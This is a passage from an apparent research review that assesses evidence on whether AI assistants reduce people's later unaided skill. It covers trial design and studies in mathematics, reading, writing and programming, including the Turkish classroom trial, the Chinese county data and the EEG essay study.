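A developer can run a randomised holdout, assigning a small share of users by chance to a different version of the assistant for, say, three months. One version might give the office worker a finished script, while the other explains the matching step first. The developer should compare everyone by the version they were assigned, including people who switched the explanations off, because those who left them on are probably keener to learn. Removing the assistant for some users would give a cleaner comparison between help and no help, but most of those users would use a competitor's instead.

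If half an office gets explanations, the other half will hear some of them from colleagues, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The developer could assign whole offices or schools instead, but then the number of offices or schools limits how precisely the trial can measure the effect. A Turkish school trial had this limitation, with 2,848 observations from only 44 classrooms.

Outages are a natural test of what users can do without a tool. ZNetwork's *the other thing work produces* describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, whose productivity rose by about 15% on average with an AI assistant. When the software went down, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. This is encouraging, but agents with more exposure to the assistant may also have been in the job longer, so they should be compared with equally experienced agents who never had it. Scientific American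 describes the opposite outcome for a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system had done these tasks for the accountants, whereas support agents read the assistant's suggestions and still have to talk to the customer.

Planned tests give the developer more control. Three weeks after someone used the assistant for a spreadsheet, the developer could send them an optional quiz with a short script to repair. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. The more reliable of the online fraction trials found a loss of 0.20 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take 400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take 1,600 per group,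 and at ten minutes each they would spend more than 500 hours on the quiz in total. If one user in twenty agreed to take it, the developer would have to invite 64,000.

Users who agree to take the quiz won't be typical. In another invented example, half of each version's users would score 80% and half would score 40%, so neither version is better. With the first version, 10% of the strong users and 5% of the weak ones take the quiz, and the average score is 67%. With the second, the weak users have come to dread working alone, and only 2% of them take it, while the strong users still take it at the same rate. The average rises to 73%, and the second version appears to have taught its users more. Paying a small random sample well enough that nearly all of them respond would be better than collecting many volunteers.

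Follow-up tasks avoid some of this because they use work the person was going to do anyway. When the office worker asks about another spreadsheet a month later, the assistant could invite her to try the matching step first and record how far she gets. But a user who learned the step may never ask about it again. People who didn't learn it will be overrepresented among those who come back, so an assistant that taught well could get worse results than one that taught badly. A drop in requests is no better a measure, since users also stop asking when they move to another product.

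Developers may prefer cheaper substitutes for testing users directly, such as simulated students or scores for how the assistant behaves in conversation. The Vector Institute's *When AI helps too much* proposes such scores for mental health support. Both substitutes still need checking against what people can later do alone.

Companies often compare versions of a product without asking users for consent. In this kind of experiment, though, one group may finish with less skill than the other, so a student with an exam coming should be able to decline. Asking for consent creates two problems. People who agree are probably more interested in learning than most, so the result will apply mainly to people like them. They will also know that a test is coming. A developer could get around the second problem by asking users to agree to one unannounced quiz in the next three months.

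The developer also has to connect what someone asked in March with what she could do in June, so it must keep a record that identifies her. In the misconceptions study, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues could match one two-month response to the right person only through an ID the participant had typed in. Their code removes IP addresses, locations and participant IDs from the files before analysis. In a workplace the record would be more sensitive. A manager who could look up how each analyst performs without the assistant might use that information to decide whom to dismiss, and analysts who suspected this would refuse the quiz or cheat on it. Reporting only averages for large groups would remove most of the danger.

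Finally, rewarding an assistant for its users' quiz scores encourages teaching to the test. If the questions are always about matching rows, training could favour an assistant that drills people on matching rows and neglects everything else they might need. Changing the questions often and including unfamiliar problems would make this harder. A developer can also make its own product look better by comparing it with a poor alternative or by picking whichever horizon gives the best results. An outside evaluator could write the questions, keep them secret, and fix the comparison and the horizon before the first user takes part.

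## Evidence from schoolwork: mathematics, reading and exams

A closed-book exam measures what a pupil can do alone, so schools already give the kind of test that an AI developer would have to build. Researchers have used exams and shorter quizzes to study the effects of AI help over periods from 15 minutes to more than two years. Several studies found that people who could get answers from a chatbot did worse without it afterwards, though some of these losses are much less certain than others. AI tools designed for tutoring have had better results.

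### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three online trials with 1,222 people in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading. In the fraction trials the assistant, GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the assistant without warning before the three test problems. Pay didn't depend on the number of correct answers and wrong answers weren't penalized, so the researchers treat skipping a problem as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

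The reading trial had 201 participants. For each question, they read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video game tournaments count as sport, and had to work out how one text's author would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. An answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast.

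| Unaided test | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The loss in reading has an effect size of −0.42 (95% interval −0.73 to −0.11). People who had used the assistant also skipped more often in the first fraction trial and the reading trial. In the second fraction trial the difference was only three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

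Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in marks in each trial. The rest came from people who tried and got the answer wrong.

The AI groups in the second fraction trial and the reading trial still did worse when Liu and colleagues excluded weaker participants. Among people who had solved all three screening problems in the second fraction trial, the AI group solved 78% of the test and the unaided group 85%. In the reading trial, the AI group scored 78% without its two lowest scorers, compared with 89% for the comparison group.

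Some smaller differences between the groups may have increased the gap. In the second fraction trial, the instructions encouraged the unaided group to use pen and paper and take their time, but invited the AI group to ask for "hints, answers, or solutions". When the assistant was removed, people in the unaided group were more likely to have written working in front of them. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice, and someone who had solved it by hand might have remembered the method or even the answer, 11/20.

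Participants who got a fraction problem wrong saw the correct solution. The unaided group made more mistakes during practice, so they saw more corrections. The study therefore compared GPT-5 to practice with feedback, which is a good way to learn fractions and more than many pupils get from a worksheet at home.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

At the end of the second fraction trial, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

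| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Unaided group, for comparison | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not necessarily causal, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions to begin with, so the comparison doesn't establish that answers do harm and hints don't.

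The 37 people who didn't use the assistant show how misleading such a comparison can be. They practised alone, as the unaided group did, but solved 12 percentage points more of the test. Their higher scores are unlikely to be due to an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably more careful or more motivated. All four groups had similar scores on the three easy screening problems, so the screening didn't reveal this difference. It could also have failed to reveal one between people who wanted answers and people who wanted hints.

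The random assignment does support a rougher estimate. The 12% who ignored the assistant averaged 89%. If having it available made no difference to them, then about 12% of the unaided group would also have ignored it and averaged 89%. The other 88% must then have averaged about 75% for the whole unaided group to reach 77%. People who used the assistant averaged 68%, so by this estimate using it lowered their average by about 7 percentage points. The study doesn't show how much of that drop came from answers and how much from hints, because nobody was assigned to receive only one.

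For *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) read students' chat logs to see how they used an assistant. The researchers taught 318 university students either game theory or Python programming. Two thirds of the students could use GPT while studying, doing a 20-minute assignment and reviewing the material. Everyone then took a 20-minute exam without GPT.

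Of the 212 students with GPT, 75 mostly copied its answers and 38 did not use it. The other 99 tried problems before asking, checked its replies or corrected its mistakes. Students who copied did little or no better in the exam than students without GPT, while the more active users tended to score higher.

These students also chose their own approach, and those who corrected GPT's mistakes were almost certainly more able, since they had to understand enough to notice the mistakes. Nobody in the Python course was in this group, because GPT made hardly any mistakes there. More active users also tended to have more prior knowledge, and in game theory they tended to come from higher-ranked universities.

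Yi and colleagues worry that AI help could widen existing gaps if well-prepared students use it better. When they accounted for how students used GPT, the link between prior knowledge and exam scores shrank by 19% in game theory and 32% in Python. So even if how students use an assistant affects how much they learn, most of the advantage of being well prepared would remain.

### Answers and hints in Turkish classrooms

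Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned students to different kinds of help in a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some classrooms practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would give answers. Others used a version instructed to give hints instead, and the rest had no chatbot. Minutes later, in the same session, everyone took an exam without AI on problems that matched the ones they had practised.

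Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data in October 2026. These are their estimates of how much each chatbot changed scores compared with no chatbot, in percentage points of the maximum mark, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Chatbot | Practice, with the chatbot | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +13.7 (4.6 to 22.8) | −5.4 (−12.4 to 1.5) |
| Hint-giving | +36.1 (27.5 to 44.7) | −0.4 (−4.2 to 3.3) |

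The exam loss with the ordinary chatbot is one of the best-known results in this field. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) give it as 17% in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*. That is the same 5.4 points as a percentage of the average score of students without a chatbot, which must have been about 32 out of 100. But the interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish a loss.

Bastani and colleagues' own calculation implied an interval of roughly −10 to −1 points, which excludes zero. The two analyses give the same estimate of the loss but differ on how much chance could have affected it. Students in the same classroom share a teacher, a timetable and any interruptions to the lesson, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. An extra student from the same classroom therefore adds less information than a student from a new one.

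The original analysis allowed for this with a method that works well when there are many classrooms. The trial had only 44 classrooms, 13 with the ordinary chatbot, 14 with the hint-giving one and 17 with neither. The analysis also adjusted for differences between teachers, but six of the 13 ordinary-chatbot classrooms had teachers with no classroom in another group, so nobody could compare those teachers' students with and without the chatbot. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used methods designed for small numbers of classrooms, which widened the interval. When they left out the adjustment for teachers, the estimated loss fell to 2.0 points.

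On these figures, a loss is still more likely than a gain, and a loss at the lower end of the interval would be very large for students who score about 32. But the trial can't support a confident claim that the ordinary chatbot did damage, or that hints prevented it. Students who used the hint-giving chatbot scored 5.0 points higher in the exam than those who used the ordinary one, with an interval from −2.0 to 12.0.

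The practice results are much more certain. Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored 36 points higher in practice than students without one, but minutes later their advantage was at most about 3 points. A developer who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the students were learning a great deal.

The hint-giving chatbot also raised practice scores more than the ordinary one. In the formula A + wC, it was therefore better on A, assisted performance, and by the best estimate also on C, the effect on later capacity. The two chatbots may have differed in more than their willingness to give answers, but a developer who wants students to learn won't always have to accept worse results during practice.

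### A surprise test after 45 days

An exam held minutes after practice can't show how much students will remember. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare ten-minute presentations about artificial intelligence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. The others could use textbooks, lecture notes, library databases and ordinary web searches.

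About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 ChatGPT users who came got 57.5% right, and the 42 other students got 68.5%. The effect size is −0.68, with an interval from −1.12 to −0.24.

The ChatGPT users had spent an average of 3.2 hours on the work, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, so they may have remembered less because they had studied less. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap narrowed from 11 percentage points to 6.5, and Barcaui concluded that ChatGPT did harm beyond shortening the work. But this adjustment in effect compares students from each group who studied for about 4.5 hours, which was long for a ChatGPT user and short for the others. ChatGPT users who studied that long might have been unusually diligent or unusually slow. The full 11 points is the better estimate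 of the overall effect of giving these students ChatGPT, which also saved them an average of 2.6 hours.

Barcaui also argues that ChatGPT users forgot faster, and presents a graph with a steeper curve for them. Only the end of each curve comes from a test. The students took no test on the first day, and Barcaui assumes that both groups knew everything then, so the ChatGPT users may have learned less and forgotten at the same rate.

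Nearly 30% of the students missed the final test. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, but they may have lost different kinds of students. Nobody checked whether the comparison group avoided AI. If some of them used it, and AI does reduce what people remember, the true loss is larger than 11 points. Each student had presented only one topic but was tested on all of them, so some scores may depend on how closely students listened to one another.

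### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China over 30 months. The local education bureau supplied homework scores, the time each student spent on assignments, and results from monthly closed-book exams. Almost none of the students used generative AI in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025. They chose their own tools, mostly Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

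The study relies on students' later reports of this use. In late June 2025, the bureau sent them a survey asking when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told them to look up the dates they had registered their accounts, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they did. The main analysis counts a student as an AI user from the month she named, whether she tried a chatbot once or used it every evening.

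The researchers then compared how users' scores changed after that month with how scores changed among students who never used AI:

effect = (users' score after − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

Scores are scaled so that the average for students not using AI is 100. Within about six months of starting to use AI, users' monthly exam scores fell from about 100 to about 80, while those of students who never used it stayed near 100, so the effect was about −20 points. Over the same period, users' homework scores rose by 18%, and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45.

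This method assumes that, without AI, users' scores would have moved in parallel with other students' scores. Before the users started, the two groups had nearly identical scores and trends, and similar family backgrounds. Users' scores didn't start to fall before the month they said they began, as they should have if many had really begun earlier. Users lost about 23% in county-wide exams, where every school had the same questions, so teachers did not create the result by changing their own exams.

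It is harder to rule out that something else changed in the month a student started using AI. A boy who loses interest in school in October might begin copying his homework from a chatbot, and his exam scores would have fallen anyway. Strömberg and colleagues argue that falls this large almost never happen without AI use. Most students were not using AI in 2022 and 2023, yet only five non-users saw their scores fall by more than 20% over six months. Lost interest is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but it could still explain some of it.

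The loss is 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for education research. If scores followed a bell curve, a student in the middle of a group of 100 would drop to about 8th from the bottom. The figure is so large partly because the researchers averaged scores over seven to nine subjects, which reduces the differences between students and makes any given fall larger in standard deviations. The effect is about half as large when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject.

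### Entrance exams and copied homework

China's entrance exams decide which high school or university a student can attend. Strömberg and colleagues found that students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower in the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower in the university one. Few students had used AI for that long by June 2025, because use stayed low throughout 2023. Among all users, scores were 7% lower on average in both exams.

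The evidence on entrance exams is also weaker than the evidence on monthly exams. Each student takes an entrance exam only once or twice, so the researchers could not check whether users' results were already falling before they started using AI. But a slower decline would be expected if AI use reduces learning, because entrance exams cover several years of work, and most users had done much of it before they had a chatbot.

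About 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest students without AI, got high marks for it and did poorly in exams. Strömberg and colleagues consider this consistent with copying, but they inferred copying from times and scores without seeing the conversations. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI had similar exam scores to them.

The essay *the 50 percent problem* disputes some readers' conclusion that AI does no harm to students who keep working. It objects that this leaves the main effect out of the comparison, because AI does its damage largely by reducing the time students spend on homework. Its author also asked Strömberg how many users had kept up long hours. Only 20 had ever averaged 75 minutes per assignment, each in a single month, and more than five months after starting, only four ever spent more than 65 minutes. There is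 therefore very little evidence about long-term users who spend at least an average amount of time on homework.

The Chinese data cannot establish the essay's claim that AI is "fundamentally harmful" to learning, because these students were using general chatbots at home, unsupervised, while doing homework they had to hand in. The harm also varied by subject and by student. Scores fell by about 27% in social sciences, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese, with larger losses among boys, younger students and high achievers. The estimated loss from five months' use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, and Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students or teachers were gradually adapting.

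### Tutors designed for teaching

The best-known positive result comes from a Harvard physics course, where Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor they had designed using principles from research on teaching. According to Strömberg and colleagues, first-year students learned more in less time with the tutor than in an active-learning class, where students solve and discuss problems instead of mainly listening.

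The Harvard tutor faced a demanding comparison because it had to outperform a class that teachers had carefully prepared, while the students who did better than AI users in the other trials had mostly worked alone. But the Harvard students were highly motivated, and the trial measured short-run learning of a small part of one course. It shows that an AI tutor can teach well under good conditions, but not how many fifteen-year-olds would choose that tutor over a chatbot that does their homework.

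*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial in British schools that used Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in their normal lessons. LearnLM, an AI model, drafted messages to students. Human tutors checked each message before sending it and approved the vast majority without changes. The trial compared this tutoring with tutoring by humans without LearnLM.

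Students in both kinds of session had a human tutor, so that comparison can't show whether LearnLM is better than practising alone or how it would do without supervision. The tutors may also have used techniques from LearnLM's drafts in their own sessions, which would have made the two kinds of tutoring look more alike. The trial found immediate benefits, but its researchers say measuring longer-term learning would require a different approach.

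AI has also done well at smaller parts of a tutor's job. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a study by Pardos and Bhandari in which students learned about as much from ChatGPT's hints as from hints written by people. It also describes Tutor CoPilot, a system that makes suggestions to human tutors, who then ask more guiding questions and give away fewer answers. A general chatbot can help in some settings too, as it did when undergraduates wrote an essay in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026).

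The strongest evidence that software can produce lasting gains comes from older programs without generative AI. Strömberg and colleagues cite trials in India in which software that adapted to each pupil improved middle-school mathematics and Hindi in both the short and the long run. In rural China, computer-assisted learning had strong effects only when staff followed the programme and monitored its use closely, whereas a teenager using a chatbot alone has no programme or supervision. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* similarly contrasts the tools that experts are carefully designing and testing with the ones students already use.

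### Why the results differ

Students who used the Turkish hint-giving chatbot did no better in the exam than students who had no chatbot, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of losses from handover and gains from scaffolding. Refusing to give answers may prevent a loss without teaching anything extra. Scaffolding also requires help that changes as the student improves or stays stuck, so a chatbot that gives every student the same kind of hint, however often she has failed, only partly meets the definition. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* reports finding no earlier study of whether restricted tutors adapt their help when a student remains stuck.

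Time spent is also an imperfect guide to learning. The Brazilian, Chinese and Harvard students who used AI all worked for less time, but the Harvard students learned more while the others learned less. A student who copies the dimensions of a garden from an AI saves time by not setting up the equation, which was the part worth practising. A good tutor could instead save her the ten minutes she would have spent working from a misreading of the question.

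Students could use the time they save to learn something else. The Chinese data allow a partial check, because they cover every main school subject. Scores fell in both geography and mathematics, whereas mathematics scores should have risen if students had copied their geography homework to spend longer on mathematics. The time saved did not make up for the loss at school, though students may have gained something that exams don't measure, such as sleep.

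The long studies provide less evidence about how long a loss lasts than their length suggests. The six months and two years in the Chinese study measure how long students used AI. Most of them presumably kept using it until the exams, so there was almost no gap between stopping and being tested. The 45-day gap in the Brazilian study is more informative, but it followed a single assignment. To find out whether students recover, researchers would have to persuade regular users to stop for a term, then compare them with students who carried on and students who had never started.

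The right comparison depends on what the student would have done without AI. The studies that found losses compared AI users with people who mostly did the work themselves, often with corrections, books or a teacher available. A fifteen-year-old who has nobody to ask at home might leave the algebra problem blank. In that case, she would lose little practice by copying the answer, and a good hint could help her more than it would help anyone in these trials. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning pupils who seldom finish their homework to a chatbot that gives answers, a tutor that gives hints, or neither, and setting an exam a month after the help ends.

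## Evidence from writing

A student who copies the answer "5 by 8" from an assistant doesn't see how to set up the equation. Someone who gets a finished letter can learn more from it, because much of what makes a letter good is visible on the page, such as what comes first, how long the sentences are and how the writer asks for a reply. This may be why AI help has done better in some writing experiments than in most trials on schoolwork, though the results also depend on how researchers score the writing.

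*Delegating Before Learning* (2026) describes how students write professional messages without AI. They check a draft for tone and format, and if something is wrong, they look for a template, a friend's message or an old email and learn from it. An assistant that immediately corrects the tone removes the need for that search, but it may also give the student a better example than they would have found.

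### Cover letters

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomised experiments on cover letters. In the first, 2,238 people recruited online edited a badly written letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making it easy to respond. One group practised by rewriting another letter with an AI tool that instantly applied the five principles. A second group rewrote it without the tool, and a third had no practice. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

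People who had practised with AI wrote better letters on their own than people who had practised without it, by 0.38 standard deviations, although they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. The advantage was 0.41 standard deviations a day later, when 87% of the participants took another test. By then, people who had practised without AI did no better than people who hadn't practised at all, so they were an easy group to outperform.

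In the second experiment, 2,997 people rewrote a letter alone and improved it the next day with help. Some used the AI tool, some used Google Search, and some received comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors. The third experiment, with 2,003 people, included a group who read an AI-rewritten letter but couldn't edit it.

Lira and colleagues also showed other people pairs of the unaided letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. The percentages are how often these readers chose letters from each group.

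| Practice with AI, compared with | Difference in unaided writing score | Chosen for interview |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | +0.47 | 54% against 47% |
| Practice alone, first experiment | +0.38 | 54% against 50% |
| Practice alone, third experiment | +0.34 | 51% against 47% |
| Google Search | +0.46 | 51% against 47% |
| Professional editors | +0.20 | 51% against 51% |
| Only reading an AI example | about 0 | 51% against 52% |

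Reading one example letter taught people as much as practising with the tool, and took about three minutes less than practising alone. The benefit was still there a day later. This is evidence against the idea that people can't learn from work done for them, since they received a finished letter and did none of the work. But everyone had just taken a lesson on what makes a letter good, so they knew what to look for. The experiments can't show whether someone who asks an assistant for a letter and sends it unread would learn anything.

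Lira and colleagues accept that examples may teach less in mathematics and programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. They also tested only a single use of AI, and the unaided test was very similar to the practice. *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval* (2026) provides some evidence of wider transfer. Participants who practised writing recipes could then apply the same principles to instructions for assembling furniture. But the five teaching methods compared seemed about equally effective, so the study provides little evidence that matching examples to each learner improved this general skill.

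### Essays on an unfamiliar subject

Someone who writes an essay has to understand the subject and present it clearly. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half of the students were allowed to use AI, and about two thirds of them did.

Immediately afterwards, students with access to AI scored about 63% on a short test, compared with 56% for the others, an effect size of 0.27 (0.25 in a March 2026 draft). A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 percentage points ahead on a longer, unannounced test. The effect size was again 0.27 despite the smaller gap, because scores on this test varied less.

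Part of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. About 5% of students without AI access broke the rules during the first test, and the rate was almost 13 percentage points higher among students who had just been allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of that gain.

Unlike in the Brazilian and Chinese studies, both groups spent about the same time on the task. Students with AI access spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result might not hold outside the laboratory, where students can use AI to finish early.

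A week later the students also wrote a new essay on the same subject without AI. Graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to scored each essay, as did an AI model. Students who had been allowed AI scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and clarity, and 0.26 higher for relevance to the question. They scored 0.20 higher for overall quality, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. In another July 2026 version of the paper, the overall gain is 0.24, and the probability of a gap at least that large by chance is about one in twelve.

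These results favour AI but don't establish that it made the essays better overall. Contractor and Reyes examined five qualities as well as the overall score, which makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. The gains in accuracy and use of evidence were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

### Asking for an explanation or a draft

From their chat logs, an AI model classified 49% of the students who used ChatGPT as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work, mostly by drafting text. The rest did both or went off topic. The table compares each kind of user with students who had no AI access, in standard deviations.

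| Use of ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, with AI | Essay alone, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly explaining | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Mostly drafting | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.54 | +0.02 |

Students who had ChatGPT draft for them handed in much better essays while they had it, but their advantage disappeared when they wrote alone. Those who asked for explanations gained little at first and seemed to do somewhat better later.

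As in the fraction trials, people chose how to use the assistant, and more curious students may have been more likely to ask for explanations. This comparison is therefore weaker than the randomised one between students with and without AI access. The groups were also small: roughly 35 students mostly asked for explanations and 23 mostly asked for drafts. Their estimates for the later test, 0.29 and 0.19, are too close to show that one use was better.

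The drafting group also did not write worse essays alone than students who had never had AI. The estimate of 0.02 is not evidence of a loss, though there were too few students to rule one out. Researchers could settle the question by randomly giving some students an assistant that only explains and others one that only drafts.

### Brain activity while writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of AI and writing, reached a much gloomier conclusion. Fifty-four people, in three equal groups, wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

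The researchers measured connectivity, the degree to which signals at different electrodes are statistically related. They reported that it was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing.

Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency ranges. Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign of possible "cognitive debt", a lasting disadvantage from having relied on the tool.

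Connectivity can suggest that people's brains worked differently during a task, but it doesn't measure how well they can write. Sensors on someone's legs would record less muscle activity in a lift than on the stairs, but they wouldn't show whether she could still climb them. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in a published critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that lower connectivity need not mean less mental engagement, since it could also reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation.

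Stanković and colleagues also question the measurement. The study counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections didn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In the beta range, the ChatGPT group even had more of these connections than people who wrote unaided. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests and did not explain clearly how they corrected for this. If there were no real differences, 1,000 uncorrected tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 50 positive results. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

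The fourth session comes closest to testing what people can do alone, but nobody who had practised without tools wrote unaided in it, so the former ChatGPT users had no comparison group under the same conditions. They had also seen the essay topics before, which could have changed how they worked. The paper also contradicts itself about which of the two groups quoted more accurately in that session.

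The difficulty with quoting in the earlier sessions is easier to believe, since people are less likely to remember sentences they didn't compose. But a writer can forget her exact words and still remember her argument. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments but did not report the results. People who used a search engine quoted about as well as those who used no tools, so the study isn't evidence that every outside aid weakens memory.

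The researchers describe the study as preliminary on the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* project page and say that it may not generalise beyond educational essays. Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical. Jones (2025), in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, quotes Makransky, an outside researcher who thinks students would and should use AI differently in real life. Participants also said they were short of time, which may have made them rely on ChatGPT more than usual.

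### Coming up with ideas alone

Larger randomised experiments have tested one part of writing, the ability to think of ideas. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people to suggest unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. For the first three objects, some people saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven general strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. After a one-minute computer game, everyone suggested uses for a new object without help.

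People who had seen the strategies produced less original ideas than people who had received no help, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. People who had seen ready-made ideas produced ideas about as original as those of people without help. All three groups produced similar numbers of ideas.

In a second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". For the first three puzzles, some received answers from GPT-4o, while others received guidance in the form of related words and encouragement to make the connection themselves. On two later puzzles without help, those who had received guidance had a solve rate 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had worked alone throughout, with a 95% interval from −18.6 to −2.7.

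In both experiments, people did worse unaided after getting help that left the final step to them. But the guidance didn't adapt to their attempts, so this is weak evidence against scaffolding. Reading seven strategies also used up some of the two minutes people had for each object. The random assignment makes the losses fairly credible as short-term effects, but Kumar and colleagues tested people almost immediately and on small puzzles. Their results are little evidence of whether someone who brainstorms with an assistant for a year will have fewer ideas for her own essays.

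### What graders reward

Writing has no answer key, so an apparent gain in ability may partly be a gain in producing what graders prefer. A complaint to a landlord can be short, well organised and polite, yet omit that the boiler has been broken for nine days. A grader who looks for clear layout might mark it above a clumsy letter that gives the date of the breakdown and a deadline for the repair, though the clumsy letter would probably be more useful.

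Lira and colleagues used GPT-4o to score letters on the five principles from the lesson, which their AI tool also applied. People who practised with the tool were therefore learning from examples that closely matched the scoring. Two human raters checked 100 letters and agreed with GPT-4o almost as closely as they agreed with each other. This suggests GPT-4o applied the principles much as people would, but not that the principles cover everything important in a letter.

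The interview choices are a useful second test because the judges could consider anything they liked. The judges still favoured people who had practised with AI over people who had practised alone, so the benefit was not limited to what the scoring rules measured. But the AI group's advantage over people who had worked with professional editors disappeared. The editors may have taught something that the five principles didn't cover, or the scores may have reflected differences too small for an employer to care about.

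Anyone assessing a writer's ability also needs to know whether she had help. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examined a tool that wrote cover letters for workers and found that letters improved most for those who had previously tailored them least well. As the gap between strong and weak writers' letters narrows, an employer may learn less about an applicant from a good letter.

A writer's voice is harder to score. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with AI access were no more alike than other students' essays, but they mainly measured similarity in content. Two students could make the same points about carbon capture in very different voices, or make different points in the same bland style. Researchers could test voice more directly by asking a teacher to match anonymous essays to students whose earlier work she knows, then checking whether this becomes harder after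 the students have used AI.

Judgement is easier to test separately from polish. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people write an argumentative essay and then evaluate passages based on the same sources. The researchers score those evaluations. Some people write without AI, some have a chatbot from the start, and some can use it only after contributing enough of their own work. A fourth group waits about as long for the chatbot regardless of what they contribute, which separates the effect of thinking first from the effect of the delay. Repeating the evaluation a month later with passages on a new subject would show whether the writers had become better judges of an argument or had only got to know the original sources well.

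## Evidence from coding and other skilled work

A program is easier to mark than an essay because you can check whether it works. But someone who gets a working program from an assistant may be unable to explain why it works or how to fix it when it stops working. Researchers have tested this with programmers and looked for similar effects among customer-support staff, doctors and lawyers.

### Learning a new programming library

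Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers, most of them junior, a task using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a download. The engineers had all programmed in Python at least weekly for over a year.

After a warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to build two features. Everyone could search the web and read instructions. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the correct solution if asked. Then everyone took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They had known the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

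The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, an effect size of −0.74. Because the study was small, a rough 95% interval runs from −1.3 to −0.2, so the loss could be fairly small or very large. The AI group also saved little time, finishing in about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Several of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

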